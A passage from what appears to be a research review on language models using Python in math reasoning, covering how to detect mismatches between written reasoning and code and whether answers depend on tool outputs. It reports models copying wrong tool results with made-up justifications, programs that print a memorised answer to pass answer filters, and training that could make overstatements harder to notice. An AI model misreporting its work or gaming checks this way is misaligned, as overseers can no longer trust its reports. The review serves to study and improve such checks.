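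These two models gained the most accuracy from the interpreter, and Claude used it on 99.8% of the problems. If heavy tool use generally damaged reasoning, Claude's solutions should have suffered most. Its step score fell by 20 points, which accounts for half of the average drop across the seven models. But GPT-5's judgments and the process reward model's scores conflict on whether the tool improved or damaged Claude's reasoning. The step score also ranks GPT-4.1-mini far above GPT-5. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that process reward models judge long chains of reasoning poorly.

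Chance could explain some of the win rates. If the comparisons covered only right answers, several models had fewer than 300 comparisons. With so few, only three results differ clearly from an even split. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 did worse with the tool, and Claude Opus 4 did better.

In this study, GPT-5 chose the problems, compared the solutions, counted the missing steps and classified the errors, and it was also one of the models under test. The researchers checked its choice of problems against their own labels, but they report no such check for its comparisons. GPT-5 was also instructed to count an "unoriginal" strategy as an error of creativity, so it might penalize a brute-force search even when the search is valid.

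Frequent code calls may be a sign of poor reasoning rather than its cause, because a model that is stuck will probably run more code. In one published example, Claude repeatedly rewrote its program while it looked for a workable approach to a problem about sets of n points. It eventually found that its constructions for n = 2, 3 and 4 matched the formula 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n, which gives 0, 1 and 4. The formula (n − 2)² gives the same three values but differs from n = 5 onwards.

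The audit does not show how common Tool-Induced Myopia is, because the researchers chose the 70 most suspicious solutions they had. Readers confirmed the problem in only 38 of them, so the measures are better for finding candidates than for counting cases. All 38 had right answers but incomplete reasoning, so an answer filter would have kept them.

### When a search is enough

Checking every case by computer is a legitimate method when the problem itself sets a finite range or an argument justifies one, as with the six consecutive integers. Mathematicians accept such proofs, including the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which reduced all possible maps to a finite list of configurations that a computer then checked.

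Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, regard this combination of reasoning and search as one of the main benefits of tools. In one of their examples, a polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, and fits inside a circle of radius a + b. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, for which this is possible. The model first reduced the geometry to an equation with one unknown x between 0 and 1:

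m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

It then had a program test all 10,000 pairs. The program found 940, which is correct. Since the problem sets the limit of 100, no pair is missing.

The test for each pair is weaker. The program moves π to the left-hand side and checks whether the result changes sign between the ends of an interval. A sign change proves that a solution exists, but the test can miss solutions if the curve crosses zero and returns within the interval. That does not happen in this problem, but the model would have needed an argument to rule it out.

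In another of Lin and Xu's examples, the move from exploration to proof goes wrong. The task is to find the largest λ such that, for any positive p, q, r and s, at least one of two cubic polynomials has a root a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|. One of the polynomials is pz³ + 2qz² + 2rz + s. The model got √3 from a simple case and tried a few others numerically, all of which gave larger ratios. It then derived this equation for a root with |b| = λ|a|:

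pa²(3 − λ²) + 4qa + 2r = 0

The trace's proof rests on the claim that every term after the first is positive, so 3 − λ² must be negative and the ratio must exceed √3 for any non-real root. But 4qa is negative when a is negative. With p, q, r, s = 1, 2, 3, 4, the polynomial is z³ + 4z² + 6z + 4, which has the roots −1 ± i, so the ratio is 1. The final answer of √3 is right, but the "general proof" is wrong. Lin and Xu present the trace as a move towards "a rigorous algebraic proof", which shows how easily a right answer and a few supporting outputs can hide a gap in the proof.

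Lin and Xu also trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning to use Python and compared it with plain Qwen3-8B, which reasoned only in text, on 512 hard problems with 256 attempts at each. The model with Python solved 82.0% of the problems at least once, compared with 68.4% for the text-only model. It still led by about nine points on the problems least suited to computation. Lin and Xu take this as evidence that tools help with abstract reasoning as well as calculation. But part of the lead could come from the extra training. Because they scored only final answers, another part could come from the model guessing a pattern after a numerical experiment.

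Some tasks require a search. *MathConstraint* (2026) contains 329 combinatorial problems in which the model has to turn a set of constraints into a program. With Python, GPT-5.5 improved from 66.9% to 80.9% and Claude 4.6 Sonnet from 18.5% to 70.5%. Sonnet used a brute-force loop in 60% of its calls. If such a loop covers every possibility and enforces every constraint, an empty result proves that there is no solution. It would be unfair to call this a substitute for reasoning, because the model had to reason to encode the constraints.

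Whether a missing derivation is a fault also depends on the task. If the task asks only for a number, a model can reasonably stop after a convincing search, provided it says the result came from a search. For example, it could accurately write "I found three sets up to n = 1,000 and have not ruled out larger ones" without a proof.

### Two remedies

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. One added a sentence after each problem telling the model to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution by mathematical reasoning.

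The other was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make it more likely to produce the preferred one. The preferred solutions came from GPT-4.1 with the extra sentence. GPT-4.1 made the rejected ones by rewriting passages that followed a code block so that they relied more on the output and skipped steps. The code, outputs and results stayed the same, so the model could not learn the preference from the answers.

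| GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Missing steps | Wins against ordinary tool use | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tool | 24.6 | 48.1 | 54.4 | 88.6 |
| Ordinary tool use | 27.0 | 49.9 | – | 85.9 |
| With extra sentence | 25.1 | 49.4 | 52.7 | 82.9 |
| After preference training | 27.6 | 46.6 | 58.2 | 83.3 |

The extra sentence had little clear benefit. It lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, and a win rate of 52.7% over at most about 250 problems could easily be chance. The paper describes an improvement in win rate from 45.6% to 52.7%, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. Ordinary tool use won 45.6% of its comparisons with solutions *without* tools. The 52.7% is a win rate against ordinary tool use, so the right baseline for it is 50%.

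Preference training did better. Its 58.2% win rate is clearly above an even split, and missing steps fell below the level without tools. The 0.6-point accuracy gain is six problems out of 1,000, so it may mean nothing. However, the step score fell with both remedies.

The instructions for the rejected passages suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests...", so preference training could also teach a model to avoid these phrases without supplying the missing argument. Its overstatements would then be harder to notice. The drop in missing steps suggests that GPT-4.1 learned to do more than avoid the phrases, but it was the only model in the experiment.

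A more specific instruction might work better than a general appeal to mathematical reasoning. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes the training of Nvidia's Nemotron models for olympiad problems, includes a prompt that requires the model to show that its solutions work and that there are no others. The model must also look for boundary cases that could break the argument, and if it cannot close a gap, it may present its strongest partial proof. For the six consecutive integers, this prompt would have required either a proof that n ≤ 6 or an admission that the search had not ruled out larger sets.

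## How can a mismatch be detected from the trace itself?

A script can find some mismatches by comparing two numbers, but finding others requires someone to work out what the prose describes and what the code does. We can test each check on six versions of the 1001 trace. In all six, the plan in the prose is to count the integers from 1 to 1001 that are divisible by 3 or 5 but not by 15, so the correct answer is 401.

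- Missing exclusion: the program leaves out the condition about 15 and prints 467, and the model answers 467.
- Overruled output: the program prints 401, but the model answers 467.
- Cancelling faults: the program prints 467, but the model answers 401 from its own sum.
- Short range: the program stops at 1000 and still prints 401.
- Redundant code: the whole program is `print(401)`.
- Different method: the prose describes inclusion-exclusion, but the program tests each number in turn.

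### Re-running the code

The most mechanical check is to rerun all the programs in a trace, in order, in a fresh interpreter. A script compares the new outputs with those in the trace, which exposes any made-up output. It then compares each output with the number reported next, which exposes the overruled output (401 against 467) and the cancelling faults (467 against 401). An answer filter would have kept the trace with cancelling faults.

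The script cannot simply compare characters, because the same value can appear in several forms. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MathCoder 2*, give two examples. In one, the text states the probability of a poker hand as 5.540678 × 10⁻⁵, while the program prints a decimal with more digits. In the other, the text has 2x − 2 and SymPy prints `2*x - 2`. Three rules cover most such cases:

- For exact expressions, subtract one from the other and have SymPy simplify the result. Zero means they are equal.
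- For decimals, round the more precise value to the precision of the other.
- For units, allow known factors, such as 100 for percentages or 60 for minutes, but only if the prose names the unit.

Rounding can hide an error. In the geography problem, this check would have caught GPT-4o's misreading, but it would have missed a report of 7/155, which rounds to the same decimal as the correct 37/819. Re-running the code and printing more digits can distinguish the two fractions, since 37/819 is 0.04518 and 7/155 is 0.04516.

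The final answer can also differ from the output for a good reason. Competition problems often ask for m + n, where m/n is a probability in lowest terms, so an output of 37/819 correctly gives the answer 856. The script should therefore check the sentence that reports the output before the final answer. Even then, a failed comparison is only a reason to read the trace, because the prose may explain the change.

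A re-run can reveal more if the program also prints its intermediate values. *StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train models to predict what code will do. GPT-4o adds print statements after important assignments, after loops and before a function returns, without changing what the program computes. Running the program then gives the true values at those points.

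If we did the same to the short-range program and included the loop variable, it would print `n: 1000`, because Python keeps the last value of `n` after a loop ends. The prose has 1001, so the mismatch would appear as two different numbers. The method would not help with a condition that the program never stores in a variable.

Wang and colleagues also found that a correct final answer is weak evidence that the values before it are correct. CodeReasoner-7B, a model trained to predict the results of Python programs, got 85.6% of the final results right on one benchmark but only 63.5% of the intermediate values. The model made these predictions without running the code, so the figures don't measure mismatches in math traces, but they show how much a check on the final value alone can miss.

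### Matching an expected value

Lu and colleagues used a value check to build a large training set in 2024. Their source was ordinary mathematical text, such as web pages and textbooks. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct received a passage and wrote four things for each complex computation in it:

1. the conditions the computation needs
2. the expression, in the notation mathematicians use for typesetting
3. the expected result
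4. a Python program that shows how to reach the result

Lu and colleagues then ran the program in the interpreter and kept it only if it raised no error and its output matched the expected result. This cut the data by about 13%, from 3.1 billion tokens to 2.7 billion.

Suppose the passage contains the 1001 problem with the answer 401. The filter would remove the program with the missing exclusion, because it prints 467. But it would keep the program with the short range, the one that uses a different method, and `print(401)`, which does no calculation, since all three print 401.

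The match would be stronger evidence if the expected result and the program came from independent sources, but the same model writes both in one response, and it writes the result first. In the 2x − 2 example, the program's last line has the comment `# Output: 2*x - 2`, which the model added before anyone ran the code. If a forum post wrongly gave 467, the model could copy that as the expected result and write a program without the exclusion, and the pair would pass. Amonkar and colleagues found many such repeated errors in their formalizer study.

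Some expected results are described in words rather than given as values, so they can't be compared numerically with the program's output. In another example from Lu and colleagues, the passage explains the binomial formula, and the model gives the expected result as the probability of exactly x successes in n trials. The program sets n = 10, x = 5 and p = 0.5 and prints 0.24609375. Lu and colleagues do not explain how they treat such cases or what rounding they allow.

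Adding the pairs of prose and code to the training data raised the score of Llama-3-8B on MATH from 34.7% to 38.4%. A 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 17.8% when trained on the pairs, compared with 16.7% for the prose alone and 14.6% for the code alone. However, Lu and colleagues did not train a model on the unfiltered pairs, so we cannot tell how much the filter contributed.

On a tool-using trace, this check works only if the prose states a value before the code runs, and plans often don't. When there is no value, we can give the plan to a second model, without the original program or its output, and have it write its own program. If both programs print 401, that is better evidence than a match between two parts of one response, but it isn't conclusive, because two models can misread a plan in the same way.

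### Changing the numbers

A faulty program can print the right value for one number and the wrong value for another. So we can change a number in the problem, rerun the program with the new number, and check whether its output still matches the result of following the written reasoning.

The table does this for the upper limit of the 1001 problem. The last column is for a program that computes how many multiples of 3 and of 5 there are from the limit but hard-codes the number of multiples of 15 as 66.

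| Upper limit | Value the prose prescribes | Short range | Missing exclusion | `print(401)` | 66 typed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 401 | −126 |
| 15 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 401 | −124 |
| 1001 | 401 | 401 | 467 | 401 | 401 |
| 1002 | 402 | 401 | 468 | 401 | 402 |
| 2000 | 800 | 799 | 933 | 401 | 934 |

Every fault changes the result at some limit, but testing a single new limit may not expose it. A limit of 12 doesn't expose the missing exclusion, because there is no multiple of 15 to exclude. A limit of 1002 doesn't expose the typed-in 66, because there are still 66 multiples of 15. One random limit exposes the short range 40% of the time, five random limits expose it about 92% of the time, and six consecutive limits always expose it.

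The check also helps when the code and the prose use different methods. The loop and the inclusion-exclusion formula give the same count at every limit, so the program computes the quantity described in the prose. The check can't detect the mismatch in the trace that overrules its program's output, because that program is correct.

For small limits, we can find the prescribed values by counting by hand. For larger limits, we can run the program that a second model wrote from the plan.

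Gao and colleagues used a similar procedure to make new reference answers for GSM8K. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) later changed inputs on a much larger scale in *ExecVerify*, though to train models to reason about code, not to compare code with prose. They had a language model write short programs and an input for each, then automatically altered the inputs while keeping their type, so a number stayed a number. Of 239,466 altered cases, 80% ran and produced a usable output, compared with 84% of the original cases.

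Their programs were functions with a clearly marked input. In a math trace, the numbers are usually scattered through the code, and a limit of 1001 may appear only as the 1002 in `range(1, 1002)`. A language model could rewrite the program to take the limit as an input, but it might silently fix the short range. Running the rewritten program on 1001 would not reveal the repair, because both versions print 401. It is safer to have a script add the same amount to the number in the problem and the number in the code. When the problem's limit rises to 1002, `range(1, 1001)` becomes `range(1, 1002)`, which still stops one short, so the program prints 401 instead of 402.

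Changing a number can leave a problem without a solution. If we change the 1070° in the polygon problem to 1080°, no convex polygon fits, because the missing angle would have to be 0° or 180°. A larger number may also make a search take too long.

### Step-reward models that see the output

Instead of writing a separate test for each fault, we could train a model to grade every step. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-PRM*, trained a process reward model for science problems in which a step can include a Python program or a web search. The model receives the prose, the code and the output of each step, so it has the information it would need to notice a mismatch. But what it learns to notice depends on the labels in its training data, which Zhao and colleagues produced in two stages:

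1. They ran the code. If it raised an error or took longer than 300 seconds, they labeled the step bad.
2. If the code ran, they had a model complete the solution K times from that step. They labeled the step good if a large enough share of these completions, called rollouts, ended in the right answer.

As a formula, a step is good if

(number of rollouts with the right answer) / K ≥ γ

where γ is the threshold. Suppose K is 8 and γ is ½. (These are made-up values.) After the short-range program prints 401, nearly all eight rollouts will probably answer 401, so the step is good. The same goes for `print(401)`. After the program with the missing exclusion prints 467, most rollouts will probably accept that number, and the step is bad. But if four of the eight recheck the count by hand and answer 401, the faulty program gets a good label.

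The label therefore reflects whether the step endangers the answer, as the step values in rStar-Math do. An LLM judge also reviews the rollouts for the choice of tool, the accuracy of its inputs and the use of its output. The judge could object to a misreported output, but no criterion covers whether the code carries out the plan, and the formula includes only the final answers. The labels can also be too harsh, because most rollouts on a hard problem may fail even after a sound step.

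Zhao and colleagues measured the result with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Sci-PRM scored 0.56 on steps with a tool call and 0.83 on steps without one. GPT-5-Mini, used as a judge without special training, scored 0.53 on steps with a tool call and 0.83 on the others.

They interpret the gap as a weakness in judging tool use, but most of it does not come from tool steps being harder to judge. F1 depends on how many of the steps are good, so random guessing also scored much lower on tool steps (0.35 compared with 0.61). Both models beat guessing by about 0.2 on either type of step. On physics problems, which are probably the closest to math, both did much better on tool steps, with 0.85 for Sci-PRM and 0.82 for GPT-5-Mini.

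Another of their results supports running the code. On tool steps from questions about molecules, Qwen3-VL-8B judged 51% of the steps correctly without running the program and 86% when it could run it. Sci-PRM, trained from the same model, reached 76% without running anything. Zhao and colleagues consider this a good compromise because a run took 283 seconds on average, mostly waiting for outside services such as protein databases. Most programs in math traces need no such service and finish quickly, so there is little reason not to run them.

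### Asking another model to compare prose and code

An LLM judge can at least try to determine whether a comment describes the line below it, or whether a conclusion goes beyond the output. Numbers and rollouts cannot settle either question.

In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 50 solutions to each programming problem, describing its reasoning before the code. They had noticed that a sound plan could fail its tests because of a missing import, and that a flawed plan could pass by luck. So they had GPT-4o judge separately whether each solution's reasoning had a serious logical flaw and whether its code faithfully implemented the plan. They discarded the solutions whose code did not follow the plan faithfully.

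The second question is the right one for a prose-to-code mismatch. It applies equally to code that passes and code that fails, so a judge could flag the short range even though the answer is 401. Two of the researchers then checked the solutions that GPT-4o had let through. They agreed well with each other (κ = 0.77), but this doesn't measure their agreement with GPT-4o. They didn't check the solutions it had rejected, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

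Wang and colleagues measured GPT-4o's accuracy on a related task, judging whether a model had correctly predicted the intermediate values of a program. GPT-4o was right 72.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B 64.8%. If the errors were independent, a judge with 72.6% accuracy would get all four values in a program right only 28% of the time. Wang and colleagues don't report what share of the predictions were correct, so it is unclear how much better GPT-4o did than a trivial judge. If 70% were correct, a judge that approved every prediction would have done almost as well.

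Current judges are probably better at this than GPT-4o, but the interpreter gets these values right every time, so a judge doesn't need to supply them. It is more useful to give the judge the real values and ask whether they fit the prose.

No published figure seems to show how well judges and people agree on prose-to-code mismatches in math traces. The figures for related tasks vary widely:

- *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) asked whether a math trace mainly tries to solve the problem or concludes that it is unsolvable. On 100 traces, the judge agreed almost perfectly with each of two people (κ = 0.94).
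- *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) asked whether code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, faithfully translates mathematical prose. An expert reviewed 138 translations that GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro had both accepted, and scored only three of them below the threshold.
- *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) asked whether two traces, one in English and one in Chinese, reason in the same way. GPT-5.6 chose the same label as the majority of people for only 42% of 60 pairs, though it was at most one step away on the scale for 96%.
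- *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) asked how well the record of a software agent's work supports its conclusions. On 50 items, agreement between judges and people was barely above chance (weighted κ = 0.12). Nearly all the ratings were within one point of each other, so a lack of variety may explain part of this.

The Lean result is the most relevant and most encouraging. If the 138 translations are typical, about 2% of the accepted ones were unfaithful, and the true figure is probably below 6%. But the expert saw only accepted translations, so the result doesn't show how many faithful ones the judges rejected. The error rate among accepted translations also depends on how many unfaithful ones the judges were given.

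In the comparison of English and Chinese traces, GPT-5.6 never chose the label "Substantially different". A judge with this tendency would rarely flag a trace whose code uses a different method from its written reasoning, such as one that describes inclusion-exclusion and then runs a loop. The question is also hard for people, since two people gave the same label only 63% of the time. A narrower question, such as whether the program tests each number or uses the formula, would probably get more consistent answers.

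Raw agreement can make a judge look more reliable than it is. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a fixed rule with an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on whether the tool outputs in 1,917 traces supported the answer. They agreed in 77.6% of cases, but would have agreed in about 75% by chance because the rule accepted only 20.9% of the answers and the judge only 6.4%. κ was just 0.09. The figures also imply that about six in ten of the answers the judge accepted had failed the rule. This conflicts with *AgentLTL*'s description of the judge as the stricter of the two, which suggests that it accepted only answers that also passed the rule.

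False comments could mislead a judge too. *Solver to System* (2026) tested judges on faulty simulation programs whose comments were missing, scrambled or deliberately misleading. An expert who reviewed 20 cases mostly agreed with the judge, and when they disagreed about whether an explanation contained a false claim, the judge was stricter. But this judge also received a correct version of each program and a note about the expected symptom. A judge of math traces has neither, so it may help to remove the comments, have the judge describe what the code does, and then compare that description with the comments.

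Withholding the correct answer from the judge may also help. Xu and colleagues provided it in their audit, but a judge that sees a right answer may be less likely to look for the short range.

### A combined procedure

The cheap checks should come first, so that the expensive ones have fewer traces to cover and more information about each. For a large set of traces that have already passed an answer filter, the steps could be:

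1. Re-run every program and compare its output with the trace and with the reported value. This needs a secure environment and usually a few seconds of computing at most. It catches the cancelling faults, and the overruled output if the answer filter has let one through. Its blind spot is a wrong program whose output the model reports accurately.

2. Add print statements and compare the intermediate values with the numbers in the prose. This takes one model call per program, and a small model is probably good enough. In a test by Wang and colleagues, a 9-billion-parameter model put the statements in the same places as GPT-4o in 84% of programs. This step can expose the short range, but not a fault in a quantity that the prose never mentions.

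3. Change the numbers. A second model writes a program from the plan alone, and a script runs both programs on about six new values, including some very small ones. This costs another model call and a dozen short runs. It exposes the short range, `print(401)`, typed-in constants and any missing condition. It fails on problems that depend on their particular numbers, and when both models misread the plan in the same way.

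4. Ask a judge about whatever is left, with the real outputs in view. Each question should concern one link, such as whether the code enforces every condition in the plan, whether each comment fits the line below it, or whether the conclusion covers cases that the program never tested. This costs one model call per question. The judge's accuracy is the main uncertainty, so it is worth planting known faults in sound traces, for instance by deleting a condition, and counting how many the judge finds.

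5. Have a person read a sample of the flagged traces and a random sample of the rest. This takes minutes per trace, but it is the only step that shows what the others missed. If a reader finds no mismatch in 300 randomly chosen traces that passed, the true rate among such traces is probably below 1%. The reader can overlook faults too, so two people should read at least some of the same traces.

A step-reward model is optional. It could help decide which traces to judge first when there are too many for step 4, since one such model, Sci-PRM, takes less than a second per step. But it would tend to rank traces with harmless mismatches among the good ones, so a high score should not exempt a trace from the other checks.

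Flagged traces should not be discarded automatically. Suppose 5% of the traces contain a mismatch, and the judge detects 80% of those but also flags 10% of the sound traces. Then only about 30% of its flags are correct. In some of the correctly flagged traces, the code will have corrected a flawed plan, and those traces may be worth keeping.

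## Does the model's answer depend on the code and its output?

Even if a trace passes every check in the procedure above, we may not know where the answer came from. To find out, we have to change part of the trace, let the model continue, and see what else changes.

### Editing a trace

In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) give a sample trace from a model they trained to use Python. The problem asks for the largest possible real part of (75 + 117i)z + (96 + 144i)/z for complex z with |z| = 4. In prose, the model reduces the real part to 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ and states that the maximum of a cos θ + b sin θ is √(a² + b²). Its program computes √(324² + 432²) and prints 540, which the model gives as its answer.

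The prose, code and output agree, and the answer is right. But 324, 432 and 540 are 108 times 3, 4 and 5, so the model could have known the answer without running anything. We could edit the trace in three places:

- **The prose.** Change 432 to 423 in the derivation, delete everything after it, and let the model write a new program. If the program contains 423, the model copied the number from the prose. If it contains 432, the model went back to the problem or to an earlier step.
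- **The code.** Change the program so that it adds 324 and 432, run it, and return the output, 756. If the model answers 756, it did not check the program against its own plan.
- **The output.** Leave the program alone but replace 540 with 450. If the model answers 450, it relied on the output.

If we edit N traces and the answer changes in n of them, the sensitivity rate is

S = n / N

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so some answers would change even without an edit. To measure this, we continue each unedited trace a second time and call the share of answers that change S₀. The effect of the edit is roughly S − S₀.

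As a made-up example, suppose we replace a correct output with a wrong one in each of 100 traces. Afterwards, 62 answers match the wrong output, 11 change to something else and 27 stay the same, so S is 73%. If 8 answers change without an edit, S₀ is 8% and the effect is 65 percentage points. Reporting the 62 separately is useful because in those traces the model adopted the false value, beyond just reacting to the edit.

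S₀ can be large. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) had AI agents repeat the same tasks with nothing changed, and two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Without that baseline, one could mistake the differences in more than a third of comparisons for effects of an edit.

A low sensitivity rate doesn't prove that the output played no part. If 540 appears in both the model's written working and the program's output, the model can still take the answer from one when we change the other. We would have to edit both to find out. If the program only prints a number copied from the prose, as the hardcoded programs in the formalizer study did, editing the output only tests whether the model detects that its own number has changed.

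A high rate isn't always good either. A model that answers 450 depends on the output, but a better model would reject that output, since cos θ = 3/5 and sin θ = −4/5 already give 540. The test should therefore include edits that repair a wrong output as well as edits that corrupt a correct one. Suppose model A changes its answer after 90% of both kinds of edit, while model B changes its answer after 20% of the corruptions and 80% of the repairs. With equal numbers of each, A has a sensitivity of 90% and B has 50%, but B uses the tool better.

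### Wrong results from a calculator

In 2024, models often failed to reject a corrupted result even in simple arithmetic. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave 300 generated equations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+ and Gemini 1.5. The prompt included a wrong result that supposedly came from a calculator. If the correct answer was 25, for example, the result could have a wrong digit (21), a wrong number of digits (205) or the wrong sign (−25).

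Accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with the best result without a tool. The models tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it. A sentence warning that the tool could be wrong raised accuracy by up to 30%.

Sun and colleagues then asked the models only to accept or reject each result, and added 300 correct results. Without a warning or step-by-step reasoning, accuracy ranged from 62% for Command-R to 92% for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. The larger models detected most of the errors, including those in equations they had failed to solve themselves. So a model may recognize that an output is wrong even when it can't produce the right one.

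Warnings also made the smaller models reject many correct results. Step-by-step reasoning caused false rejections too, often because the model miscopied the equation and then relied on its own calculation. This is the same kind of mistake as in the Tool Ignored cases, where models overrode correct outputs.

All five models were much worse at rejecting wrong results when the correct answer was above a million. This matters for math traces because large numbers are one of the main reasons to use code. But these models are old, and they had not written any code or derivation of their own, whereas a model that has just derived 540 has more reason to question an output of 450.

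### Newer models and errors without a message

Kraishan tested newer models on longer tasks, such as managing files, booking travel and trading shares. The six models were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, in pairs with and without extended reasoning. In each trial with a fault, one tool call either failed with an error message or returned a plausible but wrong value, for example a number off by 20% to 60%.

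The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an injected error message, but in only 58.8% of trials with an injected wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, partly because the tools sometimes produced real errors. Subtracting this baseline leaves about 65 percentage points for error messages and 32 for wrong values.

The models with extended reasoning noticed problems 9.3 points less often than their counterparts without it, although they changed their next action more often. Asking the agents to check each result made no difference, whereas the warning in the calculator experiment did. An LLM judge did the labeling and agreed with a human on 85.9% of 92 trials (κ = 0.69).

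Mismatched programs in math traces, such as the one that stops at 1000 instead of 1001, usually cause quiet failures. Kraishan's tests used a faulty tool, but in a math trace the model wrote the faulty program itself and may repeat its misunderstanding when it checks the output.

### Editing the reasoning before the tool call

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) edited the intermediate structure that the model writes before its answer. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns this structure into the final answer, so each edit has exactly one correct result. In a chemistry grading task, for instance, the model marks each criterion on a list as true or false, and the score is the sum of the points for the true ones. Flipping one entry should change the score by a known amount.

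The other tasks were fact-checking, checking statements against tables, and tracing code. The code task, CRUXEval, is the closest to a math trace. The model receives a short Python function and an input, writes down the values of the variables step by step, and predicts what the function returns. The researchers then changed one of these values and asked the model for the result again.

The experiments covered 12 open models with random sampling turned off, which removes most of the variation between runs. The table gives some of the CRUXEval results. A prediction is consistent if it follows from the written steps, even if those steps are wrong.

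| Model | Consistent before the edit | Consistent after the edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 55% | 35% | 30% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 66% | 27% | 24% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 74% | 17% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 60% | 47% | 43% |

The largest Qwen model was the most consistent before the edit and the least consistent after it. The original traces alone would have suggested that its answers came from the written steps. Somov and colleagues think the stronger Qwen models worked out the answer directly from the function, which was still in the prompt. Where the original steps were correct, the edit made them wrong, so the model had to work from the function to get the right answer. Its low consistency after the edit is evidence that it didn't depend on the steps, but not that it was bad at tracing code.

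Across most models and tasks, the model followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that fixed one. Some of this difference may arise because an edit could fix an error only where the model had already made one, and those cases were probably harder.

In another experiment, eight of the models passed the intermediate structure as an argument to a tool, which applied the rule to get the final answer. Somov and colleagues edited the structure and checked whether the argument contained the edited version. They compared the share of cases that were consistent before the edit with the share that were consistent both before and after. With the tool, the gap was below 3 percentage points for most combinations of model and task. On CRUXEval, even the Qwen models that had ignored the edited steps now passed them to the tool. The main exceptions were two small models on chemistry grading,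 Gemma-2 2B (26 points) and Falcon-3 3B (18 points).

The tool call can depend strongly on the written reasoning when the model only has to copy from it. In a math trace, the model usually has to translate "exclude the multiples of 15" into a Python condition, which leaves more room for error. The tool's result also counted as the answer, so the model could not ignore or misreport it.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. For Qwen-3 8B on fact-checking, the gap without the tool is 41 points in the main results but 63 in the tool comparison. A small gap can also occur when a model performs poorly. Llama-3.2 3B had a gap of zero on the table task because it was never consistent, even before the edit.

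Somov and colleagues also tried telling two models that the structure might have been edited and took priority over the original question, with mixed results. Training a model to prefer responses that followed the edit worked better. For Qwen-3 8B on chemistry grading, it raised the share of cases with both predictions consistent from 52% to 73%. But the training rewarded the model for following an edit even when the edit contradicted the evidence in the question, so a math model trained the same way might accept a bad program more readily.

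### Changed steps, unchanged answers

An edit can change what the model does next without changing its answer. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions about small details in large images by writing code to crop them. When two earlier models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, answered correctly, their crops showed the relevant object only 57% and 43% of the time, respectively. Even when a crop showed the object, the model may not have used it, so the researchers also interfered with the crops.

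They masked the returned image, removed it, or replaced it with noise or a random crop from elsewhere. They recorded whether the reasoning, the next tool calls and the answer changed. The table gives the range across the four kinds of edit.

| Model | Reasoning changed | Next tool calls changed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 16.8–39.7% | 2.6–18.3% | 1.0–4.2% |
| DeepEyes | 2.6–6.3% | 0–0.5% | 4.7–5.8% |
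| CodeV | 79.2–90.1% | 24.1–50.8% | 8.0–9.6% |

Hou and colleagues had rewarded CodeV for useful crops. It nearly always reacted to the edit, often by switching to another way of answering, but gave the same answer at least 90% of the time. Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its tool outputs. The figures support this for the reasoning, but much less for the final answers. Hou and colleagues don't report how often the reasoning or answers changed in repeated runs without an edit.

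With noise, DeepEyes changed its answer in 5.8% of cases but its reasoning in only 2.6%. So in at least 3.2% of cases, the answer changed while the reasoning stayed the same, and someone reading only the reasoning would not notice.

These results concern images and don't show how models treat Python outputs, but the same design would work for a math trace. We could hide the output, remove it, or replace it with a random number or the output of an unrelated program. We should also try a plausible wrong value such as 450, because a model may reject an absurd number without checking anything. We should record whether the model questions the output or rewrites its program, not only whether it changes its answer.

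### What does running the code contribute?

A more drastic intervention is to skip running the code. In the comparison by Tong and colleagues described earlier, running the code raised accuracy by 31.6 points over prose, while having the model simulate it added only 0.15 points (95% interval −0.30 to 0.61).

Because the simulated and executed answers came from the same programs, we can compare them case by case:

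| | Simulated answer right | Simulated answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Python's answer right** | 15.76% | 33.08% |
| **Python's answer wrong or missing** | 1.61% | 49.55% |

The models got the wrong result about two-thirds of the time when they simulated a correct program. When the program was faulty, their own answer was right only about 3% of the time. That 3% is an upper limit on how often simulating a faulty program led to the right answer, since a model may have ignored the code and answered the question directly.

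These models could rarely work out the right result themselves, so they would have had little basis for rejecting a wrong output. Many competition problems, by contrast, can be solved by hand in a few steps. Since Python's result counted as the answer, the comparison measures how valuable the output is, not whether a model that reads it will use it.

Tong and colleagues also tested whether answers depend on written reasoning by giving models a question alone, with prose reasoning, or with prose translated from a program. Both kinds of reasoning raised accuracy compared with the question alone, so on these tasks the answer did depend partly on the text before it. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds was not significant.

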